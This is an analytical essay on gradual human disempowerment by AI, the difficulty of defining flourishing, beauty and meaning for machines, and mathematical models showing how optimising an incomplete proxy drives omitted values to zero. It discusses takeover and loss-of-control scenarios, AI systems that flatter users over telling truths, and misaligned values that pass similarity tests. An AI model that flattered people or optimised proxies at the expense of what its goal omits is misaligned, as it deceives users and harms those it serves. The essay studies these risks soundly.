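Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let social systems keep each other in check, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, can also transmit harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence legislation and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people has a similar reason to lobby for permission to do it and to advertise the results.

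Even a well-meant remedy can have this effect, and redistribution is the main example. Suppose machines now drive the buses, and the government taxes their owners and pays the man with the bad knee what he used to earn. He now depends on the government for his income, but his recovery no longer brings in any tax, and he can't strike if ministers cut his payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the job of keeping the economy aligned with people passes to a government that has fewer reasons of its own to care about them.

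Dependence alone does not make people powerless. Pensioners already live largely on state payments or savings, and politicians in most democracies are careful not to annoy them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves, and the state still needs those workers. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, the vote would be their only remaining leverage over the state.

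*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post from August 2025 on the forum LessWrong, contains a partial solution. The state could give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without asking the government for it each year. In the comments, Kulveit objected that property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. They do, but confiscating what people already own is usually harder than letting a payment fall behind inflation.

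Other fixes also move the problem elsewhere. If governments protect people from manipulative AI content, they gain power over what citizens read and believe. If citizens get more direct power over the government, whoever shapes their opinions gains power too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a more basic objection, that since all three systems start out serving people fairly well, they might reinforce one another in continuing to do so. People with money could pay for culture that is good for them and for politicians who protect their money. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go the other way, especially if the belief that people should hand over power quickly became popular. Mutual reinforcement explains why a change in one system might spread to the others, but not whether the change helps or harms people. The argument still needs an outside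 pressure that pushes the systems away from serving people, and the main candidate is competition between firms and between states.

### Many small harms and then a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very capable AI system causes one abrupt catastrophe, with a more gradual "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

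Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Surveillance has spread in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. A healthy society could probably survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. Past some threshold, a modest disturbance can make society collapse.

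Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles gradual disempowerment in that no single step looks fatal, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes both as gradual loss of control. But the two would look quite different to someone living through them. Kasirzadeh's steps are mostly visible harms, such as fraud, attacks and unemployment, which give people reasons to object. Many of Kulveit and colleagues' steps look like improvements, and their scenario could end with public services still working well. In the notation of Sienicki and Sienicki, Kasirzadeh's collapse belongs in $P(E \cap C)$, since it includes a catastrophe.

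Backup systems, better security and unemployment insurance would help a society absorb shocks, but would do little for people who had lost their influence while society kept running smoothly.

### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička criticises both scenarios for leaving out resistance. This is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh's sketch of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, though mainly to explain why AI-equipped governments could prevent them. Still, neither paper says much about who would organise against the change or what they might achieve.

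English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects future opponents of AI to include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. They could face "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on AI and who would defend it politically. Psychology also gives some reason to expect resistance, because people who feel that a freedom is under threat often try hard to restore it.

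Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, partly because institutions differ. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection, and China's government can control both deployment and public debate. Jedlička also uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. For example, if enough voters believed that machines were about to replace them, they might force governments to stop development before advanced AI existed.

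These points make a smooth slide much less likely. But most of the resistance Jedlička describes works only while institutions need people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts, whereas a strike by people whose work nobody needs would be only a demonstration. Resistance should therefore work best early, when the harm is least obvious. Jedlička concedes that a society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt, and that suppressing a revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

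### Whether ownership would preserve human power

Economists respond to the loss of wages by arguing that if machines do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to the machines' owners, who are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument and adds that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that.

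One reply is that most people can't buy the investments that matter. A co-author of Kulveit's pointed out in the comments that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. As a hypothetical example, if total wealth grew by 30% a year while the investments open to the public returned 20%, someone who reinvested everything for 20 years would end up about 38 times richer but with only about a fifth of their original share of the total. They would probably be quite pleased, even though they had lost power relative to others.

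Another commenter noted that the same restrictions apply at least as strongly to AI systems, so the gains would go to the few people with access. That seems right, and it makes the worry less about machines and more about a small group of owners.

Kulveit compares future owners to the British king, who has almost no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. A commenter objected that kings lost their power when Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, which looks more like an AI takeover than a gradual drift. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another co-author, offered a better comparison, the English aristocracy. It owned the land, had the political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others.

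Commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, since few people now regret the aristocracy's loss of power. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, whose lives clearly mattered. Whether losing power to machines could also be good depends on whether the machines would have lives worth caring about, or would at least care about ours.

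*Economic Efficiency Often Undermines Sociopolitical Autonomy* (Ngo, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust ownership as a safeguard. Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. Economists tend to ask what people will do at the margin, but political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a ruler who executes a few people for disloyalty can change how everyone else behaves. On this view, a shareholder with a large dividend and no way to resist confiscation is rich but not autonomous, while the poorer bus driver had some leverage because he could always stop driving.

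Ngo still considers property rights among the best lines that a population can agree to defend against an expanding state, partly because everyone can see when someone crosses them. Their strength depends on whether people are willing and able to defend them, and owning property doesn't by itself make people willing or able.

### Whether loyal AI advisers would be enough

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how everyone could lose their influence, even if most people did. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If developers had solved alignment, those people could ask a truthful, highly capable AI whether they were about to lose control. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and their AIs could help them negotiate. The post's guess is that every human losing power despite solved alignment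 is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Handing over decisions might then be a good thing. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system could make better decisions and give them more effective control. This fits Chin and colleagues' definition, under which delegation can increase control.

Kulveit's answer depends on whom the machines would serve. A government's AI systems might be loyal to the government as an institution, in which case the people nominally in charge could end up approving whatever the institution needed. Or the systems might be loyal to the president personally, which would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship. They could also be loyal to each citizen, but it's unclear why a government would buy such systems for its own offices.

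Political leaders may also fail to act on good advice. One co-author observed that they already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Another thought some leaders would knowingly let their AI take over eventually in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power first, and that even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the strongest case it can against its own view. In this scenario, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and their politics, so companies stop selling ones that deliver unwelcome truths. Rival countries can't check each other's AI systems without inspecting code and training data, which neither will allow because it could reveal secrets. The few people who still want the truth own less than 1% of the world's wealth. The author found this argument more convincing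 than expected but still doubted it, because AI systems have to be truthful where people can check their answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions.

The objection about elites works well against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people outside the elite. Sienicki and Sienicki note that their single number for human agency doesn't specify how influence is distributed. That distribution is most of what matters here. If a few hundred people keep control of everything, humanity has not lost control of its future in the strictest sense, but everyone else, including the bus driver, has lost their share of that control.

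The post also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it appears and better AI could help solve it. Waiting would be sensible if people kept their ability to respond. But if they lose leverage as institutions need them less, the best time to act may come before there is good evidence of the problem.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues would first measure AI's share of economic output, separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They would also track who produces the culture that people consume and how complex legislation has become, since people can't easily contest laws they can't understand. Displacement is hard to tell from useful help. A minister who uses AI to understand a bill has gained influence, while one who signs whatever it drafts has lost some, but the figures would count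 both as users. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline may be too subtle to detect until people have already ceded authority. Even for military systems alone, it calls for a formal definition of the problem before anyone tries to measure it, perhaps with studies that follow institutions over time.

Governments could limit AI systems more directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They could also tax AI revenue and use the money to support people's incomes and human participation in important sectors.

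Irwin and colleagues have worked out one such tax in some detail. AI companies already charge by the token, a small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. A token tax would add a percentage to that bill, so at a rate of 10% the government would collect 10 cents on \$1 of use. The tax would go to the customer's country, so countries without AI companies of their own could collect it, and companies could less easily avoid it by moving data centres.

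A tax on AI tokens would be hard to collect. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check companies' reported token counts against independent logs. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the models' workings. Nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so a tax introduced now would need the intrusive inspections. Companies that run open models on their own computers could escape the tax unless governments tracked the hardware. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

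The larger problem is that the tax would do little to slow the loss of jobs. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, so a firm that replaced its purchasing department with software would pay nothing. The tax would mainly replace lost revenue, which is valuable but shifts the burden to the state. Taxing final consumption does give governments some reason to want people to have money to spend, but less if the government supplied that money. Irwin and colleagues recognise the political danger and want legislation in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

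Kulveit and colleagues also suggest strengthening people directly through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that would argue for each person's interests at the speed of the systems people face. The bus driver could have a delegate that read every transport bill and objected on his behalf. But he would then be delegating again, and would need some way to know whether the delegate was arguing for what he wanted or for what was easy to record about him.

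Kulveit and colleagues have doubts about all of these proposals. Limiting AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to evade the limits. A country that adopts limits alone may fall behind others whose citizens have less power, so Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Making the state more democratic could also leave it more exposed to a culture shaped by machines. They still believe that people can intervene, but they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, or even a compelling picture of a society in which very capable AI does most of the work and people keep real influence.

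## Why meaning, beauty and flourishing are hard to define for a machine

Suppose the hospital's managers stop using waiting times as the goal and ask their supplier for software that makes patients' lives go better. The supplier asks what "better" means, and the managers can't say. According to Premise 3, something important will be left out at this point. Philosophers have worked on the question for more than two thousand years without agreeing, and the gaps in their best answers suggest what a machine built on each answer would neglect.

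### What a machine would do with each theory of well-being

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The three main theories equate it with pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) lists a fourth, perfectionism, the view that people live well by exercising human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom.

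A machine that maximised pleasure would count the pain in the man's bad knee, which the waiting-time software ignored. But if a drug that kept him cheerful in his flat cost less than an operation, the machine would choose the drug, because on this theory the knee matters only while it bothers him.

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) gives the best-known objection to the pleasure theory. Nozick imagined a device that could make people feel they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank without knowing it. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody made. In a later version, he described someone whose critics snicker in private, whose partner is unfaithful and whose children secretly detest them.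 This person never finds out and is perfectly happy, but few parents would want such a life for their child.

People might refuse to plug in for other reasons, such as attachment to the life they already have. Readers also disagree about what Nozick's argument is, and *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that the passage may work as a Rorschach test. But premise 3 needs only the modest conclusion that many people care about something besides how their lives feel. If they do, a machine that maximises feelings will neglect something they care about.

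A machine that satisfied desires would avoid this mistake for anyone who wants a real friend or a working knee. But people often want things that don't do them much good. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that they may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. People also come to want less when their circumstances limit them. After a year indoors the man may have stopped wanting to go out, and software that granted his every request would then record no problem. It could even improve its score by changing his wants, since a taste for television is easier to satisfy than a taste for dancing.

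Defenders of the desire theory can answer that only informed desires count, roughly the ones a person would have after learning the facts and thinking about them. This is a much better theory, but nobody can observe those desires, so the machine would again be working from a proxy. Nozick also thinks the theory gets the order wrong. In his view, people want contact with reality because it is valuable, and it would be valuable even if nobody wanted it.

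Given a list of things that make a life good, such as friendship, a machine could recognize that a man alone in his flat is missing something, even if he never complains. But it might then send a volunteer every Tuesday and count the visits as friendship. Somebody still has to define each item, decide how much it weighs against the others, and notice what the list omits.

Adding up the scores also ignores whether a life gets better or worse over time. Nozick compares two lives with the same total happiness, one of which steadily improves while the other steadily declines. Most people would prefer the life that improves, and would give up some happiness to have it. A machine that adds up each year's score would rate the two lives equally.

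Laukkonen and colleagues would combine the theories of flourishing instead of choosing one, because virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching those goals tends to make people happy. This works well when the theories agree. But if an honest prognosis would make a patient miserable, the combined theory doesn't specify whether the machine should put truth or happiness first.

### Why no rule captures beauty

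Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, distinguished two kinds of remark about a vase. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that it is pale and curved, but it takes some taste to see that it is delicate. Sibley accepted that the vase is delicate because of features like its colour and curves, but he denied that any set of such features, however large, guarantees that a thing is delicate.

Sibley argued that aesthetic words differ even from the many ordinary words that lack a strict definition, such as "intelligent". Being good at chess can only count in favour of someone's intelligence, and if they have enough abilities of this kind, we can't deny that they are intelligent. By contrast, the pale colours, slim shapes and gentle curves that typically go with being delicate go equally well with being insipid or anaemic. Similarly, the regular metre that gives one poem its power makes another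 monotonous.

Rules can still exclude some aesthetic qualities. A painting of a few pale bars on a fawn ground can't be garish. Sibley allowed for marginal exceptions, such as glassware that looks more delicate the thinner it is. But he thought a richer vocabulary, or even a vast collection of samples, would never yield the missing conditions, because an aesthetic quality depends on one particular combination of features and a slight change might ruin it.

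So nobody can give a programmer a reliable test for beauty. The hospital could specify pale walls, plants and natural light, forbid anything garish, and still end up with a corridor that depresses the people who walk down it.

Sibley's argument also bears on learning from examples, which is how most AI systems now acquire whatever taste they have. He imagined a man who hides his lack of taste by observing carefully and working out generalisations. The man often says the right thing, but he is guessing. If somebody told him that a clumsy vase was delicate and gave plausible reasons, he couldn't detect the deception.

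This is a good description of a program trained on labelled pictures, but it doesn't prove that such a program must do badly. Sibley was explaining what it takes to grasp a concept, and his argument doesn't limit how often a guesser can be right. Since aesthetic qualities depend on visible features, they could follow a pattern that is too intricate for anyone to state but that a program could approximate from enough examples. People using such a program to choose wallpaper may not care whether it perceives these qualities or guesses them.

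The difference matters more when a machine searches for the most beautiful thing it can find. Suppose the guesser correctly judges 95 of every 100 vases in an ordinary shop. If he picks the highest-scoring vase from a billion possible designs, he will tend to pick one that his generalisations overrate, another example of Goodhart's law. People with taste could correct him, as long as some remain. Sibley remarked that in a world of people like the guesser, nobody would have a use for the concept of delicacy.

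### Why meaning needs a person and a worthy object

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. Someone has to love a thing that is worth loving and engage with it, for instance by making it or looking after it. If Wolf is right, a machine couldn't measure meaning by asking people how fulfilled they feel, or by asking experts to rate what those people do.

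Meaning in this sense is separate from both happiness and duty. Wolf gives the example of visiting her brother in hospital, where she spends a depressing hour in a cramped room with someone irritable and in pain. She goes because she loves him, not because she believes the visit is good for her or morally required. A machine that scored the visit by her mood, or by its benefit to the world, might well advise her to stay at home.

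Wolf's main test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones. Sisyphus would then get the top score on a survey of fulfilment, and Taylor thought his life would be a good one. Wolf disagrees, because nothing ever comes of the work. She suspects that Sisyphus must now be either deluded about the stone or too dull to notice that the task is futile.

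Wolf then supposes that the stone, unknown to Sisyphus, scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village. An outside rater would now score his work highly, but it is hard to see how the work gives his life meaning if he doesn't know or care about the village. Adding the two scores wouldn't solve the problem. A Sisyphus who loved the stone and happened to scare the vultures would do well on both, even though what he loves has nothing to do with what makes the work worthwhile.

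The weak point in Wolf's account of meaning is the idea of worth. She suggests that useful activities are more likely to have it than useless ones, and she doubts that a life spent copying out *War and Peace* by hand would be meaningful, but she offers no theory of objective value and no foolproof way to identify it. A critic can reasonably ask who decides that the copyist is wasting his time. If nobody does, and meaning is only fulfilment, then meaning is much easier to measure, but a machine could also supply it with an injection, as the gods did for Sisyphus.

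### A future that keeps everything except boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Value is Fragile* that errors in specifying human values would matter enormously. On this view, value is complex because people care about many different things, and fragile because losing just one of them could leave a future with almost no worth.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. This is Nozick's experience machine on the scale of a civilisation. A third mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky is unsure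 whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily come to value novelty for its own sake, even though exploring is useful. A machine looking for the best way to achieve its goal would explore only as long as exploring helped, and then repeat the best method it had found. People want some novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. Greater intelligence wouldn't lead the machine to correct its goal either, since it would judge any correction by the goal it already had.

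The examples are persuasive about a machine that lacks one value entirely and is powerful enough to rearrange everything to suit its other values. They are less persuasive about a machine that has learned a rough version of every value, which seems a more likely result of training on human writing. The essay doesn't explain how accurate those versions must be to avoid a bad outcome, and mathematical work on omitted goals has had to add assumptions to get a definite answer. The outcome also depends on whether one system controls the future or many compete, although Bostrom's example of joyless workers suggests that competition might not preserve play either.

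Premise 3 doesn't need the strongest version of the claim. Software that handled everything well except loneliness would still leave the man alone in his flat, and that is bad enough to support the premise even if nothing else in the world goes wrong.

### Whose idea of flourishing the machine would follow

People also disagree about what flourishing is, as well as how to balance its parts. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Aristotle placed flourishing in virtuous activity, Confucian thinkers in harmony and obligation within a hierarchy of relationships, and Buddhists in freedom from craving. From a Buddhist point of view, a machine that gets better at satisfying cravings might leave people worse off.

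Many cultures value safety, relationships, and being able to act and to make sense of one's life. Laukkonen and colleagues would build on these values, but they concede that some traditions rank them below collective stability or institutional authority. They also accept that no neutral position exists, so anyone who calls for aligning AI with human values does so from within some culture.

They worry that because a few companies train the models everyone else builds on, one set of values could spread to schools, clinics and courts all over the world. That would be risky even if the values were the best available, because people change their minds about how to live. Software that locked in the respectable view of a good life in 1900 would have steered most women away from university. The calcification of goals that Chin and colleagues describe would then apply to the goal of living well.

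Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore want many centres of oversight instead of one. Communities would adapt models to their own values, and people could choose a system that holds them to their long-term goals or one that simply follows instructions. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values". They also describe an experiment in which about a thousand members of the public helped draft principles for a language model.

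This seems much better than a single official answer, but it relies heavily on people choosing well. Someone who prefers flattery to truth may choose the flattering system, which is the same difficulty the desire theory faced. If designers prevent that choice, they are imposing a view of the good life after all. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the problem and don't claim to have solved it.

### Goods that delegation itself destroys

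Even if the hospital could buy software with a perfect description of flourishing, some goods would disappear once people delegated enough, because those goods consist partly in people doing things themselves.

In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine, which could make its user feel that they were writing a great novel. He then imagined a "result machine", which would bring about in the world any result that its user would have produced, so the novel and its readers would be real. What disturbed him about such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

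Achievement is the simplest case. A helicopter can put someone on a summit, but they won't have climbed the mountain. Self-direction is similar. If a machine assigned the man with the bad knee the job he would have picked, he still wouldn't have chosen it. Mutual recognition requires something from another person, since part of the value of an apology or a word of thanks is that somebody meant it. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, asks readers to imagine thanking a teacher for a moving lecture and learning that ChatGPT wrote it. Most people would feel that they had lost something, even though the words are the same.

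None of the three readings of premise 3 describes this loss. Even if the machine had the concept of achievement, cared about it and worked for an institution that rewarded it, it could preserve people's achievements only by leaving some of the work to them.

People need not keep every task, since software can put referral letters in order without making anyone's life poorer. Boyd decides which tasks to keep by asking whether the thinking involved matters only for its result or also for the process. People will answer differently, and an institution that pays for the work will usually care only about the result.

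Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, deciding is calculation and could in principle be programmed, while choosing requires judgement and takes in things like emotion. He thought computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among his examples. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes his fear that people were forgetting "how to say what is worth counting and why".

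The claim that computers will always lack wisdom is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, but Weizenbaum had another argument that doesn't depend on it. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes him as saying that, however intelligent machines become, there are "acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans". The best reason is probably that people who make a judgement have to answer for it and keep the ability to make the next one. This reason is more convincing for psychotherapy than for battlefield planning, because if a machine's plans killed fewer civilians, more of them would die if we insisted on human planners.

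A less demanding rule than Weizenbaum's would let machines propose important decisions as long as a person approves each one, but that approval can become a formality. Boyd describes Maven, an American targeting system in which a person decides whether to fire. News reports suggest that the operator has far too little time to check the machine's information, and so is nominally responsible but mostly just presses a button.

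### Acting well without a definition

The best reply to much of this is that people can't define flourishing either. Parents raise children without a theory of well-being, and a good nurse can tell that a patient has given up without being able to list the signs. A machine might also manage without definitions if it can learn what these people learned.

Sibley gives some support to this reply. He noted that children learn many aesthetic words young, from examples rather than rules, and that critics often get others to see a quality by talking and pointing. Examples might therefore teach a machine what rules can't. But a machine would have to learn only from the record people left, without a child's advantage of having feelings and a body much like the teacher's. Testing, rather than philosophy, has to show how much language models have learned from that record.

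Delegation can also leave people more time for the goods that only they can produce. Wolf observes that time spent on fulfilling projects is not available for anything else, so someone who lets software do her tax return may gain an evening to play her cello. Boyd borrows Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind and compares AI to an electric bike, which can take riders further or let them coast. Laukkonen and colleagues call the better outcome "scaffolded autonomy", in which a person relies on AI the way a client relies on a lawyer's superior knowledge but keeps the final choice. They suggest measuring whether a system helps people finish a task while building their skill to do it alone.

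Some people seem to protect these goods once they recognise them. Boyd cites the philosopher Jennifer Frey, who found that students in her honours college almost never used AI to cheat, because they saw their humanity as at stake in their education. Those students had chosen a demanding course and had a teacher who could explain why it was worth the effort. Employees have less say over which tasks they delegate and how they use the time saved. The hospital's managers dropped the objection step so that specialists could spend longer with patients, but in a year with less money they could have cut the specialists' hours instead.

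## What mathematical models show about goals that leave something out

Yudkowsky's warning that losing one value could ruin the future depends on what strong optimisation does to things its goal leaves out. Several mathematical models of this effect show under which assumptions an omission causes a large loss and which remedies might prevent it, but not whether a real machine's goal leaves out meaning.

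### What happens to the attributes a goal omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if it satisfies the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The robot receives a proxy for $U$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and it keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

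Their first theorem is that if these changes settle down to a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. The robot lowers the omitted attributes to free up resources, and needs no hostility to them to do so.

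Losing an omitted attribute might not matter much if it were unimportant. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or unacceptable, however low the standard for "acceptable" is. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before.

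Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

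### Dividing 100 units between output and meaning

A smaller example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose a community divides 100 units of time between producing output, $x$, and whatever gives its members' lives meaning, $y$, such as friends or music. The table gives the true value of each division under two possible formulas.

| Output $x$ | Meaning $y$ | $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ | $\ln x+\ln y$ |
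|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |

With square roots, the best division is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 14.1. A system that maximises $x$ alone puts everything into output, which gives a value of 10. If it then doubles the community's resources, it puts all 200 units into output and the value returns to 14.1, so the community has twice the resources but is no better off than it was with an even split. If the system had left $y$ at 50 and put the other 150 units into output, the value would have been 19.3, close to the maximum of 20.

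A community that started at 20 and 80 would have good reason to like the system at first, because moving the first 30 units helps. Most of the damage comes late. Raising output from 50 units to 90 lowers value by about 1.5, and raising it from 90 to 100 lowers value by another 2.6.

With logarithms, the loss can grow without limit. Each time $y$ falls to a tenth of its previous level, value drops by 2.3, and output would have to grow tenfold to make up for it. No amount of output can compensate for a $y$ of zero. The choice between the formulas therefore depends on the ethical question of whether enough wealth could make up for a life with no meaning in it. Someone who thinks so should expect an omission to do serious but limited harm, while someone who doesn't should worry much more about losing the last few units of $y$.

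### When an omission leaves people worse off

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but objects to the conditions of the second. They can be too weak to guarantee harm, because the omitted attribute may reach its minimum before the loss outweighs the gains elsewhere. For example, if the community had started with 20 units of output and 20 of meaning, and wasted the rest of its time, its value would have been 8.9, and the system that abolished meaning would have raised it to 10. The conditions are also too strict, since they exclude any utility function with a worst possible value. People can surely lose by pursuing a proxy even if there's a limit to how bad things can get.

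Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

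Actual Balance seems the better test for premise 3, because it asks whether people would lose something they already have. A community that starts at 50 and 50 meets this condition as long as its resources stay at 100. If growth raised them to 400, an all-output life would be worth 20 on the square-root formula, and the community would no longer meet it. An economist who expects machines to make everyone very rich can therefore accept the first theorem and still deny that people will end up worse off. On the logarithmic formula, this reply fails however much resources grow.

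### Goals that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

Adding meaning to the goal may not be enough, because, as Neth pointed out, a proxy might include every attribute and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this criticism of the earlier model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who deploy an agent once its values pass some test of similarity to human values. They call the agent's values *$\eta$-catastrophic* if, as its power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human value of the result ends up at or below $\eta$, wherever the agent starts and however it optimises. They ask whether such values can pass the test.

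In one version, the agent cares about every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently. If the possible states are bounded, $\eta$-catastrophic values can pass exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier, where increasing any attribute means reducing another, is worth $\eta$ or less to people. In the community, the division of 100 and 0 is on that frontier and worth 10, so an agent that values both output and meaning could still abolish meaning.

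Even an agent that isn't perverse can eliminate meaning. A system that maximises $x + 0.9y$ gives meaning ($y$) 90% of the weight of output ($x$), yet it sets $y$ to zero because each unit of time always scores slightly more when spent on output. The weight is nearly right, but the formula ignores diminishing returns, such as the tenth hour with friends being worth less than the first. When the formula includes them, errors in the weights matter much less. A system that maximises $\sqrt{x} + 0.5\sqrt{y}$ gives meaning half its proper weight, but still chooses $x = 80$ and $y = 20$, for a true value of 13.4. If it gives meaning only a tenth of its proper weight, $y$ falls to about 1 and the true value to 10.9.

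Cross and colleagues also consider tests that compare an agent's values with people's state by state. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, and people rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent that agrees with people on three of the four settings but rates the crash at 1 will cause the crash. If the possible states form a continuum, Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass any such test that requires less than perfect agreement, because the disagreement can be confined to a very small region around the worst state.

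The result concerns what is possible and, according to the paper, doesn't show how likely training is to produce such values. The spike is an odd thing for training to produce. A badly shaped trade-off is much easier to imagine, since people often write simple weighted sums.

### How much a safe goal would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a goal must contain to be safe. They study goals that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Such goals are attractive because a developer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

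Performance counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$. The threshold is no higher than what people would get from an agent that knew nothing about the world or their goals, which would be useless but mostly harmless. It is higher than what they would get from a very capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to theirs. Let $q$ stand for that second value plus half its standard deviation, and let $p$ be the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number of bits of information that a safe goal must carry about people's preferences is then at least

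$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right].$$

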